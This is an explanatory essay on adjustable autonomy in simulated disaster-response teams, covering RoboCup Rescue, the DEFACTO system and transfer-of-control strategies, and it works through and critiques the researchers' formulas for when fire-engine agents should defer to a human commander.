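# Human coordinators in simulated disaster-response agent teams, and when more human decisions make the team worse

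## People and software agents fighting simulated fires

In a human–agent team, people and computer programs work on the same job and share its decisions. Disaster response is a common test case because the decisions are urgent, numerous and easy to get wrong. In the mid-2000s, computer scientists at the University of Southern California and Carnegie Mellon University let volunteers share command of simulated fire engines that could also coordinate themselves. In some trials the team saved fewer buildings with a volunteer than without one, although earlier work had led the researchers to expect that a person would help.

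In these simulations, several buildings in a city are already burning, and each fire spreads to neighbouring buildings unless fire engines contain it quickly. There are only a few engines, between four and ten in the 2005 experiments, so someone has to decide which engine goes to which fire, and decide again whenever a fire goes out or a new one starts. Each engine has a software agent, a program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts without step-by-step instructions. The agents can exchange messages and divide up the fires themselves, or the incident commander, the person in charge of the response, can decide. In the experiments, a volunteer or a simulated human played the incident commander.

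### Who holds a decision, and for how long

Most workable arrangements lie between these two. An engine's agent might choose most of its fires itself and refer the rest to the commander. Adjustable autonomy is an agent's ability to change how much it decides itself, for example by passing a decision to a person or taking it back.

The hard part is knowing when an agent should pass a decision to a person. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) reviewed the rules earlier systems used. Some agents asked a person whenever the expected benefit of asking exceeded that of acting alone. Others asked when they were very uncertain, when a mistake could do serious harm, or when they lacked the ability to decide. Under all these rules, the agent chose once, either deciding alone or asking a person and waiting as long as the answer took.

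That is tolerable when one agent serves one person and nobody else depends on the result. In a team it can cause problems, as the same researchers found in their own office. Their system, Electric Elves, gave each member of a research group an agent, named Friday, that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user for presentations. An early version learned from past examples when to act and when to ask its user. When it asked, it waited indefinitely for a reply, so if the user did not respond, the other people at the meeting had to wait too. The agent often could not tell whether its user had seen the question.

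The obvious fix was a time limit, so Friday acted on its own after five minutes without an answer. Performance improved, but new failures followed. One agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the time limit forced it to make a decision it was not equipped to make. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was correctly applying a rule it had learned, but the postponements greatly inconvenienced everyone invited. An agent that hands over a decision permanently may never get an answer, and one that automatically takes the decision back may judge the matter poorly. The agent needed a plan for both possibilities before it asked anyone.

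Scerri and colleagues called such a plan a transfer-of-control strategy. It sets who gets a decision first and who gets it next if no decision is made. The strategy is written as a string of letters read from left to right, with A for an agent and H for a human. In AH1H2, the agent tries to make the decision first. If it fails, the decision passes to the first human, H1, and if H1 does not decide, to the second human, H2. For a fire engine, this could mean that the agent looks for a fire it can reach, asks the incident commander to choose if it finds none, and asks a deputy if the commander does not respond.

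A number in brackets sets a time limit. H(5)A gives the human five minutes to decide, then returns the decision to the agent. Without a number, control passes at whatever moment gives the best expected result. The 2002 version of the notation adds the letter D, for an action that gains time by changing the team's arrangements, such as telling the others that a meeting will start late. In ADAH, the agent tries to make the decision, obtains a delay, tries again and only then asks its user. Delays inconvenience the rest of the team, so the agent has to plan the whole sequence in advance. For example, one long postponement could have replaced the 50 short ones.

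Longer strategies are not always better. Scerri and colleagues worked out when one type of strategy beats another, and concluded that none is best in every setting. A plain H, which asks the person and waits, can still be the right choice, for instance when the person reliably answers or waiting does little harm.

Fires are a poor candidate for that exception. A late answer about a meeting wastes the invitees' time, but fires can multiply while a team waits for an answer, leaving it with more decisions to make.

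### The simulated city

The researchers needed to repeat city fires under controlled conditions, so they used RoboCup Rescue, a disaster simulator that a wide research community already shared. After an earthquake struck Kobe in 1995, the Japanese government decided to promote research on large urban disasters. *RoboCup Rescue Robot and Simulation Leagues* (Akin, Ito and colleagues, 2013) describes the annual competition that grew out of this decision. RoboCup, which runs international robotics contests, first demonstrated the rescue simulation in 2000 and made it an official event a year later. University teams wrote the software that controlled fire brigades, police forces and ambulance crews in a simulated city after an earthquake. The maps could hold up to 5,000 buildings, 30 agents of each type and 200 civilians in need of rescue.

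The simulator consists of several programs running together, coordinated by a central program called the kernel. RoboCup (2022) lists separate components for agent movement, building collapse, clearing blocked roads, fire outbreaks, the spread and extinction of fire, and injuries to people. Kobe is one of the standard maps.

Assigning fire engines is difficult for several reasons. Fires grow fiercer over time, and collapsed buildings block roads. No agent sees the whole city, and agents can share only some of what they know. Under the competition rules for the year of the fire-engine experiments (RoboCup, 2005), ordinary agents could see 10 metres and be heard 30 metres away, although they could notice a fire from farther away the longer it had burned. Each could send four short radio messages and receive four in each of the 300 steps of a run. Under the same rules, an extinguished building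 could catch fire again unless it had burned down completely, and engines could water buildings that were not yet alight, so sending an engine to the nearest fire was not always the best choice.

The competition was still running two decades later, but it stopped being an independent league at the international event after the 2025 contest in Salvador, Brazil. In *Celebrate 25 years of RoboCup Rescue Simulation*, Visser (2025) described this as the end of a journey begun in 2000. The competition may continue at regional events.

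How to score a run is less obvious than it looks. In the official contest of 2005 the score was

V = (P + S/S_int) × √(B/B_int)

where P is the number of agents still alive at the end, simulated civilians included; S is their remaining health and S_int the total health at the start; B is the building area that escaped destruction and B_int the total area at the start. A slightly burned building counted as one third destroyed, and so did one that had only suffered water damage. Suppose that 80 agents survive with 90 percent of the original health, and that 64 percent of the building area is intact. The score is then 80.9 × 0.8, or about 65. Ten more deaths would lower it to about 57, and so would the loss of another 15 percentage points of building area. The formula thus puts lives and property on one scale, with an exchange rate that somebody had to choose.

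The fire-engine experiments used a simpler measure, the number of buildings saved. In *The Future of Disaster Response*, Schurr, Marecki and colleagues connected the simulator to DEFACTO, their own system for dividing decisions between a commander and the engines. They compared every result with a volunteer commander to the result of a fully autonomous team, in which the agents made every decision. Without that baseline, a high count would be little evidence that the commander had helped, since the engines might have done just as well alone. Counting only buildings also avoids the question of how to weigh lives against property, but only because it leaves lives out of the measure.

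### Two reasons to involve a person

If the engines can coordinate themselves, why have a commander at all? Schurr and colleagues gave two reasons.

A human commander may be better than the software agents at some of the coordination because the commander may know more. A fire engine's agent has information about its own surroundings and must ask the other agents for the rest. A commander may have a view of the whole city, general knowledge about fires and buildings, and support tools that the agents lack. These advantages help only if the commander can use them. RoboCup's *Research* page describes the same trade-off for any central controller in the simulator, which may have a more complete picture of the situation but whose commands may not reach distant agents over unreliable communications.

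The other reason is that some decisions belong to people on moral or political grounds, regardless of who would decide better. Schurr and colleagues give the example of a civilian inside a burning building. The human who would go in should decide whether to accept the job, not the software that represents that human in the team. They also treat human control of critical decisions as a precondition for using such teams where they could cause physical, financial or psychological harm.

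A count of buildings saved can test only the claim about knowledge, which is that a commander with a view of the whole city assigns engines better than they assign themselves. More buildings should survive if that is true, and if fewer survive, the wider view brought no net benefit in that run. Neither result shows who was entitled to decide. If a commander sends two engines to protect a hospital while three empty warehouses burn, the score shows a net loss of two buildings. It leaves out the reason for the order and the fact that a city might insist on having a person give it.

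The distinction had already come up in practice with Electric Elves. Some users wanted to make certain decisions themselves, regardless of what the agent calculated. Scerri and colleagues added safety constraints, which let a user forbid the agent to take particular actions or require it to take them, instead of treating the user's wish as another benefit to weigh against the costs. This seems the right way to handle the moral and political cases. It also means that even if a fully autonomous team gets the best score in an experiment, that doesn't show that a fire department should use it.

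### Four ways to lose buildings

A commander improves the team's score only if the benefit of a wider view outweighs four drawbacks. Each drawback reduces the number of buildings saved, so to tell them apart, experimenters also have to measure things such as how many orders the commander gave and how many engines went to each fire.

The simplest way human decisions can make the team worse is by causing delay. A person takes longer than a program to read a map and choose, and the fires grow in the meantime, so even an excellent order may arrive after the fire has reached the next building. When decisions reach the commander faster than he can make them, they queue and the delay grows.

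Schurr and colleagues supposed that limited attention, as distinct from slowness, would prevent a person from controlling every engine in a large team. The person would concentrate on a smaller group and leave the other engines underused. Another RoboCup event, in which one operator typically directs about eight simulated robots searching for victims, gives this some support. The operator has to confirm every possible victim by eye, and Akin and colleagues report that the workload is high enough to favour teams that automate as much as they can and involve the operator only when needed. Searching for victims is a different task from assigning fire engines, but the bottleneck is similar.

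A commander may also make poorer decisions than the agents would have made, although the researchers initially assumed that the human would be the better judge. A plausible reason is that a person with the global view may still lack an accurate, up-to-date picture of what each agent faces on the ground, as *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) notes. The quality of a person's decisions may also change as the team grows. After their first results, the same group checked whether the volunteers' assignments had deteriorated, and *The DEFACTO System* (Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, 2005) includes that analysis.

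Finally, an order can clash with what the agents are already doing. Suppose three engines have agreed to fight a large fire together, and the commander calls one of them away to a new fire. That engine loses the time it spent on the road, and the two that remain may no longer be enough for the large fire. This can happen even when the commander is paying full attention and gives the order promptly, and the same order might have been a good one had the engines been idle. The damage occurs because the commander and the agents are both making decisions for the same engine. Giving one of them permanent priority does not solve the problem, because sometimes the new fire is the more important one. Schurr and colleagues concluded from the earlier disaster simulations that a team of agents can neither accept nor reject human input blindly.

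## How DEFACTO divided decisions between a commander and fire engines

DEFACTO gave its fire engines several rules for involving the commander, so the team could treat some human decisions differently from others. The name stands for Demonstrating Effective Flexible Agent Coordination of Teams through Omnipresence. "Omnipresence" refers to a display on which the commander can look at any part of the city, and "flexible" refers to the choice of rules. The US Department of Homeland Security paid for the work through the Center for Risk and Economic Analysis of Terrorism Events (CREATE), a research centre at the University of Southern California (USC).

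The scenario reflected the centre's interest in terrorism. Someone fires a shoulder-launched missile at an airliner as it comes in to land at Los Angeles International Airport. The airliner crashes into the city, fires start in several places, and many civilians may be critically injured. Schurr and colleagues discussed this scenario with the Los Angeles Fire Department and CREATE staff, who considered it a serious concern. DEFACTO models only the fires, not the attack or its long-term consequences.

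The researchers used maps of a densely built square block of Kobe and of the USC campus, where the buildings stand farther apart. A late decision is likely to do more harm on the Kobe block. The campus had the advantages of being familiar to people at the university and quick to model in three dimensions. Software automatically separated the buildings from the ground in LiDAR data, which are distance measurements made with a laser. Modelling the campus and its surroundings this way took two days, whereas modelling a city by hand can take months or years.

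### A training tool and a prototype

At the time, the Los Angeles Fire Department trained incident commanders by projecting an image of a disaster onto a screen. The trainee sat at a desk and directed an assistant who took notes, while other firefighters at the back of the room talked to the trainee by radio, acting out a scenario fixed in advance. The department had to take these firefighters off duty for the exercise.

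In *DEFACTO*, Schurr, Marecki and colleagues proposed using software agents to simulate firefighters' tactics and decisions. A trainee could try a tactic and watch its consequences. The researchers expected this to allow larger and more realistic exercises with fewer people. They also presented DEFACTO as a prototype for real disasters, in which agents would help fire engines plan routes and even choose which fire to fight.

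A trainee who loses many buildings may learn a lot from the exercise, but the same orders would be bad in a real fire. The number of buildings saved is therefore a reasonable measure for the prototype but a poor one for the training tool. Evaluating the training tool would require comparing commanders who had trained on it with commanders who had not.

The researchers cited weaker support for using DEFACTO in training. They demonstrated the system repeatedly to police and fire officials in the Los Angeles area and reported very positive feedback. Michael Lewis, a captain in the Los Angeles County Fire Department, said that a good simulation had to reproduce the communication problems of a real fire, and that DEFACTO focused on them. His opinion suggests that the researchers had chosen a relevant problem, but we can't tell from it whether a commander would learn to handle that problem better.

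### From a burning building to an engine on the road

Each fire engine in DEFACTO has a proxy, a piece of coordination software that represents the engine in the team and negotiates with the other proxies. The proxies run a program called Machinetta, which the researchers wrote in Java and made freely available. It has five parts:

- a working memory, which holds what the proxy currently believes about the situation;
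- a coordination module, which works out who should do what;
- an adjustable-autonomy module, which determines whether the proxy should make a decision or leave it to a person;
- a module for messages to other proxies;
- a module for messages to the team member that the proxy represents, in this case the engine.

The proxy's parts exchange information only through the working memory, so a programmer can replace the rule for consulting a person without rewriting the rest. This is useful in an experiment that compares such rules.

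Suppose an engine on the campus comes across a burning building. Its proxy adds the fire to its working memory. Machinetta holds templates for team plans, each with conditions that must be true before the plan starts. A new fire meets the conditions of the firefighting template, so the proxy creates a plan for that building.

The plan lists roles, the separate jobs that the fire requires. Schurr and colleagues give the examples of checking for civilians, making sure the power and gas are off, and spraying water. The plan can also set constraints between roles, for example by requiring one job to finish before another begins, or forbidding a job unless someone is doing another. It doesn't specify which engines will do the work or what messages they must exchange, so the proxies have to decide. A large team usually has many such plans in progress at once.

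To find an engine for each role, the proxies pass round tokens. A token is a message that represents one role, and the proxy that holds it must either accept the role for its engine or send the token on to another proxy. The first proxy to handle the token also attaches a threshold, the minimum capability that an engine needs for the job. Schurr and colleagues give the procedure as an algorithm, which applies two tests. A proxy can accept a role only if

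capability of the engine for the role ≥ threshold of the token

and only if the engine has the resources for this role on top of those it already holds. If it lacks the resources for all of them, the proxy keeps the roles that make the best use of the engine's capabilities and sends the others away as tokens.

In an invented example, four engines can each fight one fire at a time, and the token for a new fire has a threshold of 0.6. Engine 1 finds the fire and has a capability of 0.7 for it, but it is already fighting another fire, for which its capability is 0.9. Its proxy keeps the old job and passes the token on. Engine 2 is idle, but rubble blocks its road, so its capability for the new fire is only 0.4, and its proxy also passes the token on. Engine 3 is idle and has a capability of 0.65, so its proxy accepts the role and the engine drives to the fire.

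The proxies assigned roles without a central dispatcher. Each needed to know only about its own engine and the token it held, which suits a simulation in which no agent sees the whole city. However, the role goes to the first engine that passes both tests, even if a better one is available. Engine 4 might be idle beside the burning building with a capability of 0.95, yet its proxy would never receive the token. A higher threshold would exclude engine 3 and let the token reach engine 4, but in another case it could leave a token circulating while the fire grew.

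The second test can also make an engine switch fires without an order from a commander. If engine 1 had a capability of 0.9 for the new fire and 0.7 for the old one, its proxy would take the new fire and release the old one as a token. Another engine would then have to drive to the fire engine 1 had already been fighting. A fair comparison therefore has to account for engines that abandon fires without human orders.

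At any of these steps, the adjustable-autonomy module can give the decision to a person. In the general design, that person may be the team member the proxy represents. In the experiments it was the incident commander, because the simulated engines had no human crews. Schurr and colleagues say that in practice the proxies make the overwhelming majority of coordination decisions and refer only key ones to people. That was the intended design, but some of the strategies they tested referred far more decisions to people.

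### What the commander sees

The commander works with a program called the Omni-Viewer, which has two modes.

Allocation mode shows a flat map of the whole area that changes as the fires spread and the engines move. A list beside the map shows the tasks that the agents have transferred to the commander, who uses this mode to assign engines to those tasks. Every fire may be visible on the map, but the commander can allocate engines only to fires that the agents have given up control of.

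Navigation mode shows the same events in three dimensions. The commander can fly to any part of the city or drop to street level to see what a particular agent faces. The researchers hoped this view would lead to better orders, because a flat map does not show what buildings hide from someone standing in the street. The full model of the city would already be on the commander's machine, so during a disaster the computers would send only important changes, such as a new fire.

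In Schurr and colleagues' example, fires break out across the campus and the commander opens Navigation mode to survey the situation. After looking more closely at one fire, the commander switches to Allocation mode and assigns an engine, which arrives and puts the fire out.

The research that Schurr and colleagues reviewed was ambiguous about whether people needed the second display. It included evidence that people learn the layout of a place less well by moving through a virtual copy than by studying a simple map, perhaps because many virtual places are bland and have few landmarks. The researchers compared the two modes in a separate test, and they switched Navigation mode off for the experiments on dividing decisions so that skill in moving around the model would not affect the results. This was sensible, but it left the volunteers in those experiments to command with only the global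 view that the map and list gave them.

### One fire under four strategies

DEFACTO's main addition to earlier work was the team-level strategy, in which the whole agent team holds the decision at some stage, written A_T. In the transfer-of-control strategies described above, each A stood for a single agent. The researchers tested two team-level strategies, A_T and A_T H, against two simpler ones, H and AH. The fire that engine 1 found shows how the four strategies differ.

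Under A_T, the fully autonomous baseline labelled A in the charts, the agent team makes every decision. The token passes from engine 1 to engine 2 to engine 3, and engine 3 goes to the fire. The commander can watch this on the map, but nothing appears on the list of transferred tasks. If all four engines had been busy, none would have gone to the fire until one became available.

Under H, every decision about assigning an engine goes straight to the human commander. The fire appears on the commander's list as soon as engine 1 reports it, and engines 3 and 4 stay idle until the commander assigns one of them. The delay may be worthwhile because the commander can see on the map that engine 4 is next to the burning building and choose it over engine 3, something the token system could not do. But the commander has to make every assignment, easy or hard, and each one takes time.

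Under AH, each agent acts individually and passes the tasks it cannot perform immediately to the human. Engine 1 is busy, so its agent sends the fire to the commander without checking whether another engine is free. If engine 3 had found the same fire, it would have started work at once without asking the commander. Whether the commander has to decide therefore depends partly on which engine finds the fire.

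Under A_T H, the decision passes through the whole agent team before it can reach the commander. Engine 3 accepts the token, so the result is the same as under A_T and the commander's list stays empty. The two strategies differ only when the team fails to make the decision. If all four engines are busy or unsuitable, the fire goes onto the commander's list instead of waiting for an engine.

The difference between AH and A_T H is thus a difference in what counts as failure. In AH, one agent's inability to take the task is enough to involve the human. In A_T H, every agent must have had the chance to take it. Suppose that each engine is unable to take a new fire with probability p, independently of the others, and that there are n engines. The share of fires that reach the commander is then

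AH: p

A_T H: pⁿ

If p is one half, AH sends the commander half of all fires regardless of team size. A_T H sends the commander one in 16 fires when the team has four engines and about one in 1,000 when it has ten.

Real engines are not independent in this way. When there are more fires than engines, all the engines tend to be busy at once, and A_T H then sends the commander many fires too. The reduction in workload that Schurr and colleagues wanted from the strategy therefore shrinks as the emergency gets worse.

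The commander also gets different kinds of problems under the two strategies. Under AH, some of the fires on the list are easy to assign because an idle engine is nearby. A_T H filters out most of these, leaving fires that no engine could or would accept. Unless an engine has become free in the meantime, the commander has to take one away from another fire or send one that the proxies had judged unsuitable. Fewer requests therefore reach the commander under A_T H, but a larger share of the commander's orders is likely to conflict with work that the agents have already started. Schurr and colleagues do not make this argument, but it follows from their definitions, and it gives a reason to doubt that the more elaborate strategy must be better.

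All three strategies that involve the commander end with H, so once a fire is on the commander's list, nothing returns it to the agents, even if the commander is overloaded and an engine has just become free. Electric Elves had the same problem when users did not reply. The notation allows a remedy, H A_T, which passes a decision from a human to the agent team. Schurr and colleagues mention this strategy but did not include it in their first experiments. If H, AH or A_T H did poorly, the reason may therefore be that decisions stayed with a slow person indefinitely, and a strategy with a time limit might have done better with the same person.

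Every proxy had all the strategies available, and the researchers wanted the team to choose among them according to the situation. In extreme cases, the team could exclude the human altogether. They cited the Los Angeles Fire Department's manual on commanding high-rise fires to support their view that this work requires flexibility. However, the experiments compared the strategies separately and did not test a system that switched between them during a disaster.

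### A decision that travels round the team

An earlier design by some of the same researchers dealt with slow answers more directly. In *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004) considered many unmanned aerial vehicles working with a few people. They wrote that asking a person is harder in a team than between one person and one agent because events continue while the decision is pending, and because the people and agents are in different places, so no single participant is well placed to notice that a decision needs human attention.

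Scerri and colleagues' solution starts by treating coordination as a job. For example, if several aircraft could survey the same area, deciding which one should do it is a separate job from the survey itself. In many systems, that decision is built into the rules by which agents exchange messages, so there is no obvious point at which to involve a person. Scerri and colleagues made it an explicit role. Software can then assess whether human input would help and assign the role to a person or an agent, as it would any other job.

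A mobile agent, a program that can move between participants, carries the decision around the group. It contains the reasoning about whether human input would be useful and a transfer-of-control strategy. In the survey example, it might first take the decision to an operator who knows the area. If the operator was busy, it could try someone else or choose an aircraft itself.

A DEFACTO token also travels round the team, but it represents a job such as spraying water on a building, whereas the mobile agent carries a decision about coordination and a plan for getting it made. Each proxy that receives a token applies the same two tests. DEFACTO had only one commander and one list, so a fire that reached the list could not be passed to anyone else. In a group with several people, a mobile agent can look for someone who has time, and it can make the decision itself if nobody answers.

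Scerri and colleagues tried the design with many aerial vehicles and a few people, and called the results initial. They claimed it let people take responsibility for key coordination decisions without slow responses putting the coordination at risk. The fallback shares a weakness with Friday's time limit, because when people are too slow, the software has to make the decisions it had referred to them for their expertise.

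## A formula for when a team should ask its commander

A team with several strategies needs a way to predict which one will do best. *The DEFACTO System for Human Omnipresence to Coordinate Agent Teams* (Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, 2005) listed the lack of tools for this as one of three gaps in earlier systems. A journal article by Schurr, Marecki and colleagues (2005) offered tools for predicting how each strategy would perform and for choosing among them. The formulas in *The Future of Disaster Response* extend the 2002 model of transfer-of-control strategies, which dealt with one decision at a time.

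### The value of a single decision

Scerri and colleagues compared strategies by their expected utility, which is the average benefit over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. For whoever holds the decision, the model needs three quantities:

- EQ(t), the expected quality of a decision made at time t. It reflects both the chance of an appropriate decision and the cost of a wrong one, so a small risk of a disastrous mistake can lower it a lot.
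- P(t), the probability of a response at time t.
- W(t), the cost of having waited until time t. It never falls as time passes, and it stops growing at a deadline, when the delay has done all the harm it can.

The expected utility of a strategy is then

EU = ∫ P(t) × (EQ(t) − W(t)) dt

For each moment, the formula subtracts the harm caused by waiting from the quality of the decision, then multiplies the result by the chance of a response. The integral adds up these products. If control passes from one holder to another partway through, the integral splits into one part for each holder.

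A small invented example shows what the formula can do. An engine's agent can make a decision of quality 6 at once, or ask a commander whose decisions have quality 10. The commander replies after one minute with probability 0.5, after two minutes with probability 0.2 and after three with probability 0.3. Waiting costs 1 after one minute, 3 after two and 12 after three, because by then the fire has spread. Asking and waiting for as long as it takes is worth

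0.5 × (10 − 1) + 0.2 × (10 − 3) + 0.3 × (10 − 12) = 5.3

That is less than the 6 the agent would get by deciding alone. But if the agent asks and takes the decision back after one minute, the value is

0.5 × (10 − 1) + 0.5 × (6 − 1) = 7

A two-minute limit gives 6.8. So the agent should ask the commander but wait only one minute for an answer. If the rule had allowed only deciding alone or waiting indefinitely, the agent would not have asked at all.

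In the 2002 model, each delaying action, D, carried a fixed penalty and gave the agent more time before the deadline. Scerri and colleagues compared H alone with HDA, which adds a delay and a final decision by the agent. Either could be better, depending on how quickly the person tended to answer and how fast the penalty for waiting rose.

### From one decision to many fires

With several engines and many fires, the harm from waiting depends on how much work the whole team has left. Schurr and colleagues therefore adapted the single-decision formula. They divided time into T steps, which turned the integral into a sum, and then added up the results over all tasks and agents.

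They also assumed that the agents were identical, so every agent's decisions had the same quality, EQ. Each agent performed exactly one task per step, so the probabilities of its working on the various tasks added up to 1, and P(t) disappeared from the original formula. A team of n engines earns n × EQ per step.

For the cost of waiting, Schurr and colleagues charged one penalty unit per step for every unfinished task. Let F be the number of fires at the start. After t steps the engines have dealt with n × t of them, leaving F − n × t. The utility of the fully autonomous strategy is

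A_T: the sum, for t = 1 to T, of [n × EQ − (F − n × t)]

This last change simplifies the formula and also makes it a better description of a burning city. The preceding line of the derivation penalized waiting only for tasks that an agent was performing. The new penalty applies to every unfinished fire, including those that no engine has reached. A fire handled in the first step adds no penalty, one handled in the second adds one unit, and so on. A fire that nobody handles adds T units.

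The formula treats all fires alike, so it doesn't matter which ones the engines fight first. It also sets how much the quality of decisions counts relative to their speed. If EQ is 5, one decision by an agent is worth as much as shortening the wait by one step for each of five fires.

### How the commander differs

The team formulas represent the commander's better judgement, limited attention and slowness as three quantities. EQ_H, the quality of the commander's decisions, is greater than EQ. AG_H is the number of engines the commander can keep usefully employed. t_H is the step at which the commander's orders begin.

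Schurr and colleagues did not commit themselves to one formula for AG_H. They required that it stay below the number of engines and below a ceiling, B, that represents the limit of the person's attention. As the team grows, AG_H should slowly approach B. If B were infinite, the commander could use every engine. One function that meets these conditions is

AG_H = B × (1 − e^(−n/B))

With B = 5, a commander could use about 2.8 out of four engines. With ten engines, the commander could use about 4.3, and the other six or so would be of no use.

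Under H, the team does nothing before t_H and pays F penalty units in each of those steps. After that, the formula has the same form as the one for A_T, but with the commander's quality and number of engines:

H: the sum, for t = t_H to T, of [AG_H × EQ_H − (F − AG_H × (t − t_H))], minus F × (t_H − 1)

For A_T H, Schurr and colleagues joined the two. The agents work until the commander starts, and then the commander takes over with fewer fires left:

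A_T H: the sum, for t = 1 to t_H − 1, of [n × EQ − (F − n × t)], plus the sum, for t = t_H to T, of [AG_H × EQ_H − (F − n − AG_H × (t − t_H))]

### Forty fires in four steps

Suppose there are 40 fires and four time steps. An agent's decision has quality 5, the commander's has quality 10, and the commander starts at step 2. The team has four engines, and the commander can use three of them.

Under A_T, the four engines earn 4 × 5 = 20 in each step. After the first step 36 fires remain, so the step is worth 20 − 36 = −16. Under H, the team earns nothing in the first step and is penalized for all 40 fires. From step 2, the three engines the commander can use earn 3 × 10 = 30 per step. Under A_T H, the agents handle four fires in the first step and the commander takes over the remaining 36.

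| Step | A_T | H | A_T H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 − 36 = −16 | 0 − 40 = −40 | 20 − 36 = −16 |
| 2 | 20 − 32 = −12 | 30 − 40 = −10 | 30 − 36 = −6 |
| 3 | 20 − 28 = −8 | 30 − 37 = −7 | 30 − 33 = −3 |
| 4 | 20 − 24 = −4 | 30 − 34 = −4 | 30 − 30 = 0 |
| Total | −40 | −61 | −25 |

The totals are negative because four engines leave many fires waiting. Only the comparison between strategies matters, and A_T H is the best of the three.

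Now give the team ten engines, of which the commander can use four.

| Step | A_T | H | A_T H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 − 30 = 20 | 0 − 40 = −40 | 50 − 30 = 20 |
| 2 | 50 − 20 = 30 | 40 − 40 = 0 | 40 − 30 = 10 |
| 3 | 50 − 10 = 40 | 40 − 36 = 4 | 40 − 26 = 14 |
| 4 | 50 − 0 = 50 | 40 − 32 = 8 | 40 − 22 = 18 |
| Total | 140 | −28 | 62 |

A_T is now the best strategy by a wide margin. The commander decides as well and as quickly as before and can use one more engine. But the agents can use all ten, and ten engines directed by decisions of quality 5 yield more per step than four directed by decisions of quality 10.

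With these numbers, the formulas for any team size reduce to

A_T = 30n − 160

H = 33 × AG_H − 160

A_T H = 9n + 33 × AG_H − 160

Bringing in the commander under A_T H is worthwhile only if the commander can use more than 7/11 (about 64 percent) of the engines. The commander could use 75 percent of the team of four but only 40 percent of the team of ten.

H always scores 9n points less than A_T H. The size of the gap depends on the numbers chosen, but under these formulas H can never be the best choice as long as the agents' decisions do more good than harm. In the 2002 model, H could be the best choice, partly because an agent could do serious damage before its user replied. In the team formulas, whatever the agents do before the commander starts only leaves fewer fires to fight.

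### Four types of commander

Schurr and colleagues plotted the formulas for teams of two to ten engines and four types of commander, combining low or high EQ_H with low or high B. They held EQ_H constant across team sizes. In each case A_T is a straight line, because each additional engine contributes the same amount.

Greater commander skill (a higher EQ_H) makes the other curves steeper for small teams, where the commander can use most of the engines. A higher ceiling (B) lets the curves rise for longer before they flatten. A skilled commander with a low ceiling greatly helps a small team, but the agents soon overtake the commander as the team grows. If the commander is less skilled but has a high ceiling, the advantage is smaller and lasts longer. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect a commander with both high skill and a high ceiling, but even then the curves eventually flatten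 and cross the A_T line.

The example can show roughly how far apart these crossings might be if a low EQ_H is 8 and a high one is 10, a low B is 5 and a high one is 10, and AG_H follows the function given above. These values are invented, so the team sizes below illustrate the pattern and are not predictions for DEFACTO.

| Commander | Smallest team for which A_T beats A_T H |
|---|---|
| Low EQ_H, low B | 3 engines |
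| High EQ_H, low B | 5 engines |
| Low EQ_H, high B | 6 engines |
| High EQ_H, high B | 10 engines |

Doubling B, the limit on the commander's attention, roughly doubles the team size at which autonomy becomes the better strategy. If that is right, anyone choosing a strategy needs to know B at least as much as the quality of the commander's decisions.

Schurr and colleagues proposed having a volunteer first command a small team, of four engines for example, under H. Comparing the result with A_T would give an estimate of EQ_H, and a higher estimate would justify involving the person in larger teams.

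A single score mixes EQ_H with AG_H and t_H. In the example, a commander of quality 10 who can use three engines and a commander of quality 15.5 who can use only two both score −61 under H. If the second commander still can't use more than two when the team grows to ten engines, their outcomes will be very different despite the same test score. Testing each person with several team sizes would help to tell such commanders apart, but it would take longer.

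The researchers also made no separate prediction for AH, one of the strategies they went on to test. In AH, each agent passes on the tasks it cannot perform immediately. The researchers refer to AH when discussing the curves, but they gave no formula for it and plotted curves only for A_T, H and A_T H.

### Idle engines and miscounted fires

The A_T H formula describes a different strategy from the one DEFACTO used. In DEFACTO's strategy, as the researchers defined it, a decision reaches the commander only if the team fails to make it, and engines that can find their own fires keep doing so. In the formula, the commander takes over every decision at t_H, and the engines beyond AG_H contribute nothing from then on. In the 2002 notation, this would be something like A_T(1)H, with the team in charge for one step and the commander permanently after that.

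This matters most in large teams. With ten engines, six stand idle for three of the four steps. If those six kept choosing their own fires at quality 5 while the commander directed the other four, and everything else stayed the same, the team would score 188. The formula gives 62 for A_T H and 140 for A_T. So in this example, autonomy scores higher with ten engines only because the formula leaves six of them idle whenever a commander is involved.

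The assumption is more reasonable for H, where no engine moves without an order. It might be partly true even for A_T H, if engines waited for a commander who had forgotten about them. But that needs to be checked in the experiments, because the formulas assume it and so can't be evidence for it.

The A_T H formula also miscounts the fires that the agents have already handled. It subtracts n fires before the commander takes over, which is correct only if the agents have worked for one step. If t_H is 3, they have worked for two steps, and four engines have dealt with eight fires. The formula subtracts only four and gives a total of −37 instead of −29. The error grows with the number of engines and with each further step of agent work. If the commander starts at step 1, the formula subtracts four fires that nobody has fought. A_T H then scores −6 and H scores −22, although the two strategies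 should be identical.

The formulas also stop counting a fire as unfinished in the same step that an agent handles it, but they count a fire handled under the commander's orders for one more step. Removing this difference would raise A_T H from −25 to −16 with four engines and from 62 to 74 with ten. The best strategy would stay the same in both cases, but it could change when the two strategies score nearly the same. As the formulas stand, even a commander who could use every engine would need a quality above 6 to improve on agents of quality 5.

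The formula also goes wrong when the team runs out of fires. The number of unfinished fires, F − n × t, should stop at zero but can become negative. Subtracting a negative penalty adds points, and the engines keep earning EQ in every step for fires that do not exist. In the example, ten engines finish the last of the 40 fires in the fourth step, so the formula is still correct. Twenty engines would finish in two steps and should score 180, but the formula gives 440. The fully autonomous strategy gains most from this mistake because only it uses all the engines throughout.

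Justifying the value of the penalty unit, which Schurr and colleagues set at 1, would be harder than correcting the arithmetic. If each unfinished fire added a penalty of 2 units per step, A_T and A_T H would tie at −160 with four engines. At 3 units, A_T would score higher even in this small team. How much a step of delay matters depends on how fast the fires spread, but the formulas have no term for spreading. F is the number of fires at the start, and delay never increases it.

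Schurr and colleagues also treated the commander's delay as a fixed number, t_H. This assumes that the team knows when orders will begin and that there are no further delays after that. The 2002 model had allowed for a person who might answer at any time or not at all. By 2008, in *RIAACT*, Schurr and colleagues listed the uncertain duration of human actions as one of the main challenges for teams working to a deadline.

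Some of the omissions make the commander look better than he may be. EQ_H is higher than EQ by assumption, and an order that calls an engine away from another fire carries no penalty. Each engine also handles one task per step on its own, so the formulas cannot represent several engines fighting one large fire together, and they do not penalize a commander who spreads the engines too thinly.

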